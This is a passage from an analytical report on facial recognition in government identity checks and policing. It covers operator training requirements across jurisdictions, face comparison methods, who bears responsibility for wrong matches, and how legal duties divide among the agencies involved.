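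Negative results need as much care as matches. In guidance for its staff, Britain's Home Office (2026) explains that "no match found" means only that nobody could match the image, not that the database lacks the person's photograph. Suppose there is an even chance that the database holds a man's photograph and that, when it does, the software misses him 20% of the time because the picture is blurred. In 100 such searches, he is in the database 50 times, and the software misses him in ten of them. In the other 50, reviewers correctly find no match. His photograph is therefore in the database in ten of the 60 searches that end in "no match", or one in six.

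In a one-to-one check, the danger is that a clerk will treat a "no" as a sign of fraud. At the invented rates used earlier, the software fails 1% of honest applicants and passes 0.1% of impostors. If one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, about ten honest people and one impostor in every 1,000 applicants will get a "no", and a clerk who suspects all eleven will be wrong about ten of them.

### What the Australian rules cover

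Clause 3.18 of the Attorney-General's Department's policy for the Face Verification Service requires users to have training in security and privacy, using the web portal and interpreting the results. Clause 3.19 adds training in "facial recognition and image comparison" for users who receive a photograph in reply. This division is sensible because an operator who sees only a "yes" or a "no" has no second face to compare.

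The training requirement in clause 3.18 works less well when an agency connects its own computer system to the service, because the registered user is then a program. The clerk who has to tell an applicant that her match failed may never have used the portal, and the clause does not clearly require anyone to teach him what that result means.

The Identity Verification Services Act 2023 goes further on face comparison. Agreements under the Act must bar a government authority from letting any employee or contractor request a photograph, or handle one received in response, unless that person has had training in facial recognition and image comparison. A fraud investigator who gets the picture from a colleague therefore needs the training, even if she has no account.

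If the authority is subject to the Privacy Act 1988, a breach of this term counts as an interference with the individual's privacy, whereas a breach of the access policy alone does not. Training people to compare faces therefore has stronger legal backing than training them to read a result. Private companies never receive photographs through the service, so the duty to train staff in comparison will not apply to them when they join.

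The access policy leaves the content of the comparison course to a separate Face Matching Services Training Policy, which does not appear to be public. The Act requires the department to publish its access policies, but a training policy may not count as one. Outsiders cannot tell how long the course lasts, whether it ends in a test or whether anyone has failed it.

In 2024, the OAIC checked the Taxation Office's agreement against the Act and found two terms missing or unclear, neither of them about training. But the Taxation Office uses the service to get a yes-or-no answer, so the comparison duty has rarely applied. The OAIC also reported that 87% of staff in the department's identity branch were up to date with their privacy training in September 2024, and the department said this had reached 100% by November. Completion rates are easy to collect, but they don't measure what staff learned.

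The Department of Home Affairs' 2018 policy for one-to-many searches set stricter terms. Every user had to train in face comparison, because a search normally returned photographs. The requesting agency also had to satisfy the data-holding agency that its users could interpret the results, and the data-holding agency could demand extra training. The current policy for one-to-one checks has no such clause. An assurance backed by test scores would have been a real safeguard, but the 2018 policy did not say what form the assurance should take, so a letter might have been enough.

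The 2018 policy also required less training for senior officers and supervisors. Senior officers who authorised sensitive searches had to learn to use the portal and interpret results, but not to compare faces. The policy required no training for the supervisors who monitored how their staff used the service.

### Duties in Britain, Europe and America

Before Home Office officers get direct access to the immigration photograph database, they must train on the system and "demonstrate they are sufficiently skilled in facial matching". The software labels each possible match High, Medium or Low. Officers must treat the label as an indicator only, decide for themselves and confirm the decision with another officer. The published guidance does not describe the test or give a pass mark.

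The requirement to demonstrate skill covers only officers who search the database directly. Other officers send a picture to specialist staff, who run the search and return possible matches. Under the Home Office guidance, the officer who requested the search must then decide whether any of the faces is the right one, and at least one other officer must also compare them. None of these officers needs to have demonstrated skill at this. The specialists have bespoke training in searching, both for internal requests and for those from outside police forces, which are covered by the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations*. For internal requests, however, they leave the decision to colleagues who may not have had any such training.

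From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use remote biometric identification systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Makers must also design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and override them. These rules cover the reading of results well, but they cover face comparison only through the general requirement of "competence". A separate article on AI literacy, as adopted in 2024, tells organisations to do their best to ensure that staff understand AI well enough for their work, but general knowledge of AI does not help an officer tell two strangers apart. The European Commission proposed softening that article as part of the Digital Omnibus.

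American guidelines on identity checks come closest to covering how to judge evidence. NIST's *Training Requirements*, a summary attached to those guidelines, lists training in face comparison for "proofing agents", who check applicants, and "trusted referees", who help applicants unable to meet the normal requirements. Both groups must also learn to examine physical evidence of identity, and referees must learn to make decisions based on risk.

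The table counts a skill only if the rule names it or clearly describes it.

| Who must train | System use | Result reading | Face comparison | Evidence judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face Verification Service, all users | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Face Verification Service, users who receive images | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2018 Face Identification Service, users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2018 Face Identification Service, authorising officers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
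| Home Office, officers with direct access | Yes | Partly | Yes, by demonstration | No |
| EU AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NIST, proofing agents and trusted referees | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Training requirements almost never cover how to judge evidence, although several of the wrongful arrests described earlier might not have happened if a detective had checked where the suspect was at the time of the crime. The 2018 Australian policy told agencies to confirm results by other means before using them as evidence, but did not require anyone to teach officers how.

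### Federal searches without required training

Many American investigators used face searches before their agencies required any training. In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial and non-profit search services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven started without requiring training. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agencies with available data ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement.

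That number is a count of searches, not mistakes. Some of the people who ran the searches may have trained voluntarily, but another MeriTalk article reports that only 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had used the service had completed the training.

Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the immigration agency ICE, introduced a training requirement in 2021, and the US Marshals Service did so in February 2023. The FBI and Customs and Border Protection kept using the services without one. The other three agencies, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the firearms bureau ATF, stopped using the services. HSToday reported that Customs and Border Protection had not assessed whether training would help staff who ran searches for other agencies' investigations. GAO recommended that the FBI adopt a training requirement and clarify its status.

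GAO recommended that ICE monitor whether staff completed their training, and by August 2026 it had marked that recommendation as implemented. But as of March 2026, ATF had still not finished a risk assessment that GAO (2021) had recommended in an earlier report on outside face recognition systems.

According to FEDweek, the missing training would have covered topics such as how the technology works, which photographs are suitable and how to interpret results. These topics concern using the system and reading its results, so an agency could teach all of them without ever asking its staff to compare two faces.

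### Comparing faces feature by feature

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of forensic practitioners, recommends morphological analysis, in which the examiner compares the shape, size and position of each feature in turn and looks closely at details such as scars and moles. FISWG prefers this to judging the face as a whole. It also advises against relying on measurements, because a tilted head or a different lens changes the distances between features in a photograph.

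A difference between two photographs counts against a match only if photographs of the same person could not differ in that way. Gwent Police's *Policy document for the use of RFR*, which covers face searches using existing images, tells operators to consider "Subject, System and Environmental Factors". A beard is a subject factor, a poor camera is a system factor and a shadow is an environmental factor.

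In an earlier example, the software suggested Martin as the laptop thief. An officer has a still from the office camera and Martin's eight-year-old licence photograph. Before comparing the two, she covers the licence photograph and writes down everything she can see in the still.

| Feature | Thief in the still | Martin's licence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline | Receding | Full | Eight years could explain it |
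| Nose | Broad at the base | Broad at the base | Weak support, because the software looks for such likenesses |
| Jaw | Narrow | Wide | Weight loss or the lens could explain it |
| Mark under left eye | Dark spot | None | Could be a flaw in the image, so check other frames |
| Right ear | Lobe hangs free | Lobe joins the cheek | Age, weight and light do not explain it |

If the ear is clear in both photographs, she should reject Martin despite the similar nose. If it is blurred in the still, she should record the comparison as inconclusive, not as a weak "yes". A second examiner should then repeat the comparison, ideally without knowing her decision.

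Writing down the thief's features first can make a large difference when the photographs seem to agree. Suppose the ears match and both photographs show a mole under the left eye. Martin starts with a 1 in 11 chance of being the thief. If he is the thief, the officer would find the mole in both images 90% of the time. Among innocent lookalikes, 1% have a mole there, so the mole is 90 times as likely to appear in both images if Martin is the thief. This raises the chance that he is the thief to 90%.

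An officer who sees Martin's photograph first may look for his mole in the still and mistake a speck of dirt for it. If that would happen with 20% of innocent candidates, the mole is only 4.5 times as likely to seem to match when Martin is the thief as when he is innocent, and the probability that he is the thief rises to only 31%. These percentages are invented, and even the higher figure rests entirely on Martin's appearance, so the police should still find other evidence before arresting him.

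### Whether training works

Much existing training does not make people more accurate. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, tested people before and after professional courses. Courses of an hour or half a day made no difference to accuracy, yet 93% of trainees believed they had improved. Three-day courses brought modest gains at best. A short course may therefore do some harm, since an officer who wrongly thinks she is an expert may be less willing to ask for a second opinion.

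The content of a course matters as well as its length. *Evaluating Training Methods for Facial Image Comparison* (Towler, White and Kemp, 2014) tested the common advice to classify faces by shape, such as oval, round or square, and found that it did not help. *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) reported better results from teaching people to concentrate on ears and facial marks, the features most useful for telling people apart. This is encouraging for the feature-by-feature method, but the gain may shrink outside the laboratory, where photographs can be worse and hoods can cover ears.

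A 16-hour course advertised on BigMarker, an online events site, is built to FISWG's minimum standard for people who use face recognition systems. It takes four half-days and covers facial anatomy and methods of comparison. That is more promising than an hour's briefing, but less teaching time than a three-day course normally has. The advertisement includes no evidence that graduates make fewer errors.

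Choosing people with high natural ability seems to achieve more than a short course. In the studies described earlier, super-recognisers did much better than students at comparing pairs of faces, and much better than passport staff at reviewing candidate lists. An employer could get part of that advantage by testing its existing staff and giving the comparison work to those who do best.

Forensic examiners did at least as well as super-recognisers in the 2018 comparison of specialists, so lengthy training may work where short courses fail. But people who are good at comparing faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job, so the result doesn't establish that training made the examiners accurate.

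Training can also address some limits of natural ability. A super-recogniser may be right without being able to explain why, whereas a trained examiner lists features that a colleague or a court can check. Super-recognisers are also no less likely than anyone else to mistake a score for a probability. The best policy is probably to select people for their natural ability to compare faces and then train them in all four skills.

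### What a meaningful certificate would test

A training certificate would be more useful if it reported how accurately the operator judged pairs of faces in a test with known answers, rather than only that they attended a course. The test should include false matches produced by the software the operator will use, not just pairs of randomly chosen strangers. It should also include many genuine matches, with the results for these reported separately, because otherwise an operator could score highly by answering "different" every time.

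The test has to be long enough that luck does not decide who passes. Suppose officers must catch 80% of false matches to pass, and one officer catches 70% in the long run. If the test contains ten false matches, he has a 38% chance of passing on one attempt and a 76% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. With thirty false matches and a single attempt, his chance falls to 16%.

A classroom test of this kind has far more mismatches than real work, which makes them easier to notice, but a realistic rate is impractical. If one pair in 400 is a mismatch, a test with thirty mismatches needs 12,000 pairs, which would take 400 hours at two minutes per pair.

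An agency could instead test ability in the classroom and use the planted mismatches suggested earlier to test vigilance at work. If one in 200 pairs were planted, an officer who reviews 100 pairs a day would see 30 planted mismatches in 60 working days. The agency would need to mark these cases in its system so that it did not issue a passport to a fictitious applicant when an officer missed the mismatch.

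Operators' tests need separate questions on reading results and judging evidence. An examiner could describe a failed match and ask what it proves about the applicant. She could also give the officer a case file containing a match, a witness's choice from a line-up, a colleague's opinion that the faces agree and a record placing the suspect's phone at the scene, and ask which item would still point to the suspect without the match. The only correct answer is the phone record. An officer who chooses the line-up should not prepare arrest warrants.

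The certificate should also expire, because an officer's accuracy may fall as her workload grows, and new software may confuse different pairs of people. The Attorney-General's Department's policy already requires agencies to reconfirm every 180 days that each user still has grounds for access to the Face Verification Service. At the same time, agencies could retest users who receive photographs and withdraw that access from anyone who no longer passes.

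## Who answers for the decision inside an organisation

Even a well-trained operator will sometimes accept a wrong match. The access policy for Australia's Face Verification Service makes the requesting agency responsible for the decision that follows a match, but an agency acts only through its staff and computer systems. Those who might have to answer for a mistake include the operator who accepted the match, the supervisor who set her workload and the senior official who chose the software. All of them may be responsible, though in different senses.

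### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a licensing agency searches its photographs for people who hold licences under two names. Dana, an operator, reviews the pairs of faces the software returns, and her supervisor, Ruth, expects her to finish 40 an hour. Dana accepts a false match between Tom, a delivery driver, and a stranger who looks like him. The agency suspends Tom's licence, and he loses six weeks' wages before he can prove that he and the stranger are different people.

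The question "Who was responsible?" may be about who caused the outcome, who had a duty to prevent it, who must explain it, or who is liable, meaning that a court could order them to pay for the harm.

| Sense | Dana | Ruth | The agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Accepted the pair | Set a target that may have made the mistake likelier | Chose the software and suspended the licence |
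| Holding a duty | To compare faces carefully and refer doubtful pairs | To set a workable pace and check the results | To treat licence holders fairly |
| Explaining the decision | What she saw in the photographs | Why she chose 90 seconds | Why Tom lost his licence and how he can challenge it |
| Liability for harm | Possible, but she would rarely pay | Possible, but she would rarely pay | Usually pays, if Tom has a valid claim |

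If Dana accepts a pair without looking and the match happens to be right, she has failed in her duty but harmed nobody. If Ruth leaves, her successor will have to explain a target he did not choose. If an agency announces that "the operator was responsible", it may mean only that Dana pressed the button, but most people will take it to mean that she was to blame.

Ruth's part in the mistake is harder to establish than Dana's. Suppose that operators accept 30% of false matches under the 90-second target and would accept 20% if they had three minutes a pair. Out of 1,000 false matches a year, 300 would then lead to wrongful suspensions instead of 200, but nobody could tell which 100 the target had caused. If the extra time would have prevented some mistakes and added none, the chance that the target made the difference for Tom is 100 in 300, or one in three. A court that asked whether the target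 had more likely than not caused his loss would answer no, and would have to give the other 299 drivers the same answer. Tom would do better to sue over Dana's mistake, for which the agency would normally have to pay as her employer, and the target might then never come up.

### Control and knowledge

The simplest answer to Tom is that the person who decides is responsible. Dana had both photographs in front of her, and she could have rejected the match the software suggested. But philosophers since Aristotle have excused people who were forced to act or could not have known better. Dana's responsibility therefore depends on whether she had control over the outcome and knew how the match might be wrong.

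Control takes more than a "reject" button. Suppose that accepting a pair takes Dana one minute, but rejecting one takes six because she must write down her reasons. She can then meet the target only if she rejects no more than four pairs an hour:

36 × 1 minute + 4 × 6 minutes = 60 minutes.

If ten of the 40 pairs are false, which is quite possible in a one-to-many search, she has to miss the target or accept at least six false matches. If she would lose her job for missing the target, she has little control over how many false matches she accepts, but some control over which ones.

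An operator can also have the authority to reject a match but lack the information to judge whether they should, as when a clerk receives only a "yes" from the Face Verification Service.

The knowledge condition requires Dana to know that even a wrong match will usually look convincing, but not to understand how the software calculates a score. If the agency never taught her this about wrong matches, the agency is largely at fault, but if it did and she ignored the lesson, her ignorance does not excuse her.

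Detective Kilmer seems to meet both conditions, if Alain Osorio's allegations are true. His department's policy warned him that a match could not establish probable cause, and no report of the case suggests that he lacked the time to find out where Osorio was working.

Dana's case is mixed, and her colleagues' results would help the agency judge it. Suppose the agency plants false matches in everyone's work. If Dana and other operators on the same target all accept about 30% of them, the job is probably producing the errors. If she accepts 60% while the others accept 30%, more of the fault is hers. Ruth's responsibility for the target does not reduce Dana's responsibility for any carelessness of her own.

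### Operators who absorb the blame

When a complex system fails, people often blame the operator without asking how much the operator controlled or knew. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, blaming an operator who had limited control protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed, but she points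 out that they had wrong information and that managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

Regulations can have the same effect. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though software controls it for most of a typical flight. Elish objects that the pilot shares control with the software but is still held fully responsible. The same objection would apply to an agency that makes the operator responsible for every match she accepts but controls what she can see and how long she has to decide.

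Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered none, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could have known about the fault only from patients' reports of pain. The public also did not hear about the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

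Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea about public blame, mainly in the United States, so they cannot show how often operators become scapegoats. She also leaves legal liability aside. With face matching, people can make the opposite mistake and blame only the machine. For example, describing Osorio's arrest as an error by AI overlooks the fact that Kilmer left the face search out of the criminal complaint.

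### When a human check protects the tool

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments encourage misplaced blame when they require a person to oversee software. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

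His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He cites research on London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When many officers make the same mistake, their training is a more likely cause than any one officer's carelessness.

His second objection, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human review makes the public more willing to accept a faulty tool. It also lets the leaders who bought the tool blame the reviewer when the software fails, while still praising the software when it works.

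Green's main example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the first known American case of its kind. Representatives of the three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief agreed, saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they put a system known to be less accurate on Black faces into use in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

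That figure weakens the chief's defence, even though a search that is wrong 96 times in 100 might still produce valuable leads in the other four. If he knew that nearly every result was wrong, he also knew how much depended on his detectives, and he had a duty to make sure that they knew it and looked for other evidence.

### The case for a named decision-maker

Green does not want governments to let software decide alone, and Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot be. There are good reasons to keep one person's name on each decision. Designers, buyers, trainers and supervisors all contribute to it, and if all of them are responsible, it may be that none of them has to explain it. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, listed this "problem of many hands" as one of the barriers to what she called answerability. Naming one person gives Tom someone to ask.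 It also gives Dana a reason to look carefully and a stronger case for refusing to work too fast to do so.

Green's evidence is less damaging for face matching than for software that makes predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Judges who overrule those predictions often make worse decisions than the software, but untrained volunteers who did not know the face-matching software's answer caught about four in five of even its hardest false matches. Green also argues that officials should improve or stop using any tool they do not trust without frequent human correction. That is too strict for a one-to-many search, which relies on a person to reject the wrong candidates.

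He also argues that even perfect review would make unjust tools look respectable. He counts police facial recognition among these tools and would ban it. Someone who thinks the police may use it with safeguards will not be persuaded by this argument, and has good reason to want better review.

The person whose name is on a decision should have to explain it, but her blame should depend on what she controlled and knew. It would also help to name a senior official who answers for the threshold, the training and the hourly target, while Dana answers for her comparison of Tom's face with the stranger's. Tom would then know whom to ask why Dana had only 90 seconds.

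### Making leaders justify the tool

Green's own proposal, institutional oversight, would require the senior official to answer in writing before anyone used the software. The agency would first have to explain why the software suits the decision. Green would let software decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests have shown the software to be trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Many one-to-one checks probably meet those conditions, but a decision to arrest someone does not.

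If people are to work with the software, the agency would also have to show by experiment that they can do their part of the work. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because it is quick, and then the staff who will do the work. The agency would keep monitoring the staff after launch. In Tom's case, it would have had to test operators at 40 pairs an hour, and Ruth could have learned about the extra errors before any driver lost his licence. The tests might also have exposed the problem with six-minute rejections. Some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval whenever staff overrule an algorithm, and Green lists this among the measures researchers should evaluate.

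The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a similar law in 2018 that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Green's proposal would put leaders' choices on record, but a council can judge only the evidence it receives. A police chief who now blames the detective could instead say that the council approved the system. The council also could not tell Tom why Dana thought the faces matched, so the proposal works best if there is also a named decision-maker.

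### Suing the officer and suing the city

Tom's agency would normally pay for Dana's negligence because it employs her. Under the American civil rights statute known as Section 1983, however, a city is not liable merely because it employs an official who violates someone's constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that the claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, the defence that Kilmer tried, but many claims against cities fail before immunity would matter.

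A failure to train officers counts as a policy only if it amounts to "deliberate indifference" to people's rights, the standard the Supreme Court set in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989). This roughly means the city ignored a known or obvious risk. Claimants normally have to prove a pattern of similar violations, which is very difficult. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Court overturned a $14 million award to John Thompson, who had spent 18 years in prison after prosecutors in New Orleans withheld evidence that would have helped him. Louisiana courts had overturned four other convictions over withheld evidence in the ten years before his robbery trial, but the Supreme Court found those cases too different from his.

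Under these rules, a written policy that a match is only a lead can protect the city and expose the officer to liability. If a detective arrests someone because of a match alone, the city can reply that its policy forbade this and so did not cause the arrest. The victim's lawyer can use the same policy against the detective, as Osorio's complaint did against Kilmer.

ID Tech reports that the complaint alleges Kilmer "failed to completely and adequately investigate or verify the identity" of the man he accused. This allegation concerns Kilmer's own conduct, but a civil rights claim against the city would need evidence of what Florence taught its detectives about the policy and how often they ignored it.

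A written policy gives a city much less protection if its officers routinely ignore it. If supervisors regularly approve warrant applications based on a match and a line-up, a court may treat the practice as the city's custom. But the first victim can rarely prove a custom, and with only about 15 known wrongful arrests nationwide since 2019, few departments have enough cases to form a pattern. Even two arrests in one place may not be similar enough to form one. In Jacksonville, for example, the software picked the wrong man in Jalil Richardson's case but correctly identified the supermarket manager in the photographs.

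Many cities pay the damages that courts award against their officers, so the victim may be compensated without the detective losing his savings. The judgment still names only the detective, and the court may never examine how his department trained him. This comes close to a legal version of Elish's crumple zone, which she wrote about in terms of public blame.

A department could show that it takes its policy seriously by having a supervisor sign each warrant application and state which evidence does not depend on the face match. The signed statements would help the department enforce the policy, and would give a later claimant evidence if the department had failed to enforce it.

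### Decisions that no person made

A program may reject an online application because the face match failed. People designed the program and chose the threshold, but nobody considered that applicant. Some Australian statutes deal with this by treating what a program does as an official's act. Others authorise automation in broad terms. According to the legal magazine LSJ, a section added to the Migration Act in 2001 allows the Minister to arrange for computer programs to be used for any decision that migration law permits or requires the Minister to make.

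The passport law is narrower. Section 46A, which Parliament added in 2023, allows the Minister to arrange for programs under the Minister's control to disclose personal information through the Document Verification Service and the Face Verification Service (Federal Register of Legislation). The Minister "is taken to have disclosed" information that a program discloses in this way. The law therefore treats the Minister as the source of the information that the requesting agency receives, but not as the person who decided whether to accept the applicant. This attribution applies only for the purposes of the passport law.

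The Parliament of Australia memorandum on the change explains that the older wording did not clearly allow fully automated disclosures, and that the volume of requests leaves no time for a person to consider each one. Organisations used the document service over 140 million times in 2022, or more than four times a second. Section 46A does not cover one-to-many searches. For those and other disclosures under the passport law, the Minister or a foreign affairs department official must still consider whether each disclosure is appropriate, necessary and lawful.

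Under section 46A, the Minister is treated as having exercised the legal power, but the Minister knows nothing about any particular match, so someone else has to explain a wrong "no". The foreign affairs department could name an official to do this and record the score, threshold and software version for each answer.

An earlier proposal dealt with mistakes more directly. The human rights lawyers' group ALHR (2018) noted that a proposed section 56A allowed for the possibility that the Minister might need to reverse a program's wrong "decision", and took this as an admission that such programs make mistakes. The *Australian Passports Act 2005* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2005), which is the Act in force, has no section 56A, and its section 46A contains no power to reverse anything. The department may be able to correct a wrong answer by other means, but it would be better if the law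 stated whose job that was.

### A tax letter that nobody read

If no statute attributes a program's output to an official, it may be unclear whether anyone made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered a closely related question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked the office to cancel. An officer typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a payout figure that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed money and paid on time, apparently saving about A$318,000. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest.

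Two of the three judges ruled against Pintarich. They accepted that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had decided when Pintarich could pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces this test to an earlier migration case about when a tribunal member's decision had become final. Nobody in that case disputed that the member had made up his mind.

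Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the usual picture of a decision, in which someone thinks and then acts, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example of a law that lets a program's decision stand as an agency's own. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown a letter because its officer had meant something else. According to The Tax Institute (2018), in October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

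Kerr's approach is fairer to people who rely on official letters, because neither Pintarich nor his bank could have known what the officer was thinking. The majority's test may also apply less widely than it seems, because the judges called it a general statement that might not apply to every issue. In this case a person had used a template, so the judges did not have to say what happens when a program acts alone.

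If courts did apply the test to automated face matching, an applicant whom the program refused could argue that the agency had not yet decided her case and must now do so. But the agency might also tell an accepted applicant a year later that nobody had ever decided to accept him. A statute that attributes the program's decision to an official would prevent both arguments.

Most rubber-stamping would probably still count as a decision under the majority's test, since a person can reach a conclusion in two seconds. Tom's case is less certain. Dana concluded that the faces matched, but if the agency's computer then suspended his licence automatically, nobody considered whether to suspend it, just as the tax officer never considered whether to cancel the interest. The agency could avoid this problem by having an official with the authority to suspend licences decide separately, after hearing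 from Tom, whether to suspend his.

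## How duties divide between the requesting and data-holding bodies

The licensing agency that suspended Tom held the photographs, ran the software and made the decision, so he had only one organisation to question. If a tax office had instead refused him because of a match against a passport photograph, relayed through another department's hub, three organisations would have been involved. Each could truthfully have told him that it controlled only part of the process. He would have needed to know who controlled each step to find out which of them could have prevented the mistake.

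### Who controls each step

The table compares three written arrangements. Australia's Face Verification Service operates under the Attorney-General's Department's access policy and the Identity Verification Services Act 2023. In Britain, Home Office guidance from April 2026 covers searches of passport and immigration photographs on behalf of the police. Separate guidance from August 2026 covers searches of the same photographs for the department's own officers, such as those in Border Force and Immigration Enforcement.

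| Step | Face Verification Service | UK police requests | Requests within the Home Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted image | Requesting agency | Police | Requesting officer |
| Database | Agency that issued the document | Home Office | Home Office |
| Algorithm | Data-holding agency, or the hub operator for driver licences | Home Office | Home Office |
| Threshold | Data-holding agency, sometimes after negotiation | Presumably Home Office | Presumably Home Office |
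| Length of candidate list | No list, because each check concerns one record | Home Office staff, who send only faces they accept | Home Office system, whose possible matches go to the officer |
| Face comparison | Software, and agency staff if they receive a photograph | At least two Home Office staff | Requesting officer and at least one colleague |
| Decision | Requesting agency | Police | Requesting officer |
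| Records | Requesting agency, with limited data at the hub | Home Office, for up to six years | Both sides, for up to six years |
| Deletion | Requesting agency destroys the image it created | Police destroy what they no longer need | Officer deletes irrelevant people's details at once |

In all three arrangements, the requesting body decides what to do about a match. The threshold entries are the least certain. The published parts of the Home Office guidance do not mention a threshold, although somebody must have decided how similar a face has to be, or how many faces the system should return.

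Driver licences complicate the division of duties in Australia because the hub operator hosts the road agencies' data. According to IDMatch's *Response to Recommendations*, published on the Australian government's website for these services, the host cannot see the personal information in the system and leaves corrections to the road agencies, yet it is the central contact for complaints. An applicant whose match fails could therefore complain to the department that runs the system, even though it cannot view her photograph. The response predates the 2023 Act, but the Act keeps the same split between the road agencies' data and the department's system.

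### One set of photographs, two sets of rules

A detective who asks the Home Office to identify a face should receive only photographs that at least two Home Office staff have compared and confirmed. An immigration officer gets the unconfirmed matches and judges them with a colleague.

Suppose the system finds ten possible matches, one of which is right. If two reviewers were as accurate as the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study and made independent errors, both would confirm the right face 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). They would also both confirm an average of about 0.4 wrong faces per search (9 × 0.21 × 0.21). These figures are the same whether the reviewers work for the data-holding team or the requesting one.

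The two rules differ in what the investigator receives. The immigration officer sees nine strangers' faces and can also get their names and dates of birth, while the detective gets such details for fewer than one stranger per search on average. But when the Home Office's reviewers reject the right face, the detective is told "no match found" and never sees it. An immigration officer who rejects the right face can reconsider if new evidence turns up before she has deleted the image. She also knows the case better than the reviewers do, though she may be keener to find a match.

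The guidance gives staff some leeway in applying the police rule. When a search produces several matches, they can send any they consider a "possible match". If police already know whom the image shows and want to find that person's other identities, the Home Office sends the records it holds and the police confirm whether they belong to the same person. A detective should therefore ask which kind of result he has received.

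The Home Office tells police not to rely on its comparison as an expert opinion. A detective can use a confirmed match to direct enquiries, but prosecutors who want to prove identity from the faces alone will need a qualified examiner.

Home Office reviewers must also take account of any other information from the police that would help them judge the match. This could lead a detective to count the same evidence twice. Suppose he mentions that the suspect probably comes from Leeds, and the reviewers, unable to choose between two similar faces, confirm the man with a Leeds address. The detective may then treat the match and the address as separate reasons to suspect that man, although the address helped produce the match. The reviewers could avoid this by recording their opinion of the faces before they read the other information.

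The Home Office decides whether a police search takes place. Its staff must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that it concerns serious crime, national security or a serious risk to life. Serious crime means any sexual offence, or an offence that could normally bring at least two years in prison and involves violence, grooming, online criminality or substantial financial gain. The theft of one laptop would probably not qualify.

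Police must also confirm that they have exhausted other reasonable ways to identify the person, and someone of about inspector rank normally approves the request. These requirements protect the many people whose photographs the software searches. But because other methods have already failed, police may know very little else about the suspect when a match arrives, so most of the independent evidence has to come from enquiries they make afterwards.

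### What the 2023 Act requires

In Australia, the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation relies on written contracts rather than having the data-holding agency judge each request. Only a party to a participation agreement with the Attorney-General's Department may request a check, and the software may compare a face only with information that another party has supplied. As far as practicable, the data-holding agency does not learn who made a request.

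The agreement must require the requesting body to assess the privacy risks and, for ordinary identity checks, obtain the person's express consent. It must not let any party use the information for marketing or to build a profile of the person. The requesting body must not use a result as the only evidence of someone's identity in court proceedings to which that person is a party. This last rule applies only in court, so it does not stop an agency from refusing a service because of one failed match.

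The data-holding body must be able to limit how others use the information it supplies. Every party must have a way to handle complaints, and all except the department must report security breaches to it. The department must encrypt the messages it relays, and its staff and contractors can go to prison for two years for accessing the information in those messages without authorisation.

The Act requires annual audits, annual reports to the department and a power to suspend bodies that break the rules. Under the access policy, the requesting agency audits its own use and pays for the audit. It should use an independent auditor if feasible, and the audit must satisfy each data-holding agency whose records the requesting agency has checked. This requirement gives the data-holding agency influence, but it is hard to reconcile with a system meant to hide who is asking. That causes little trouble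 while the service has only one regular customer, since the passport office can easily guess who it is.

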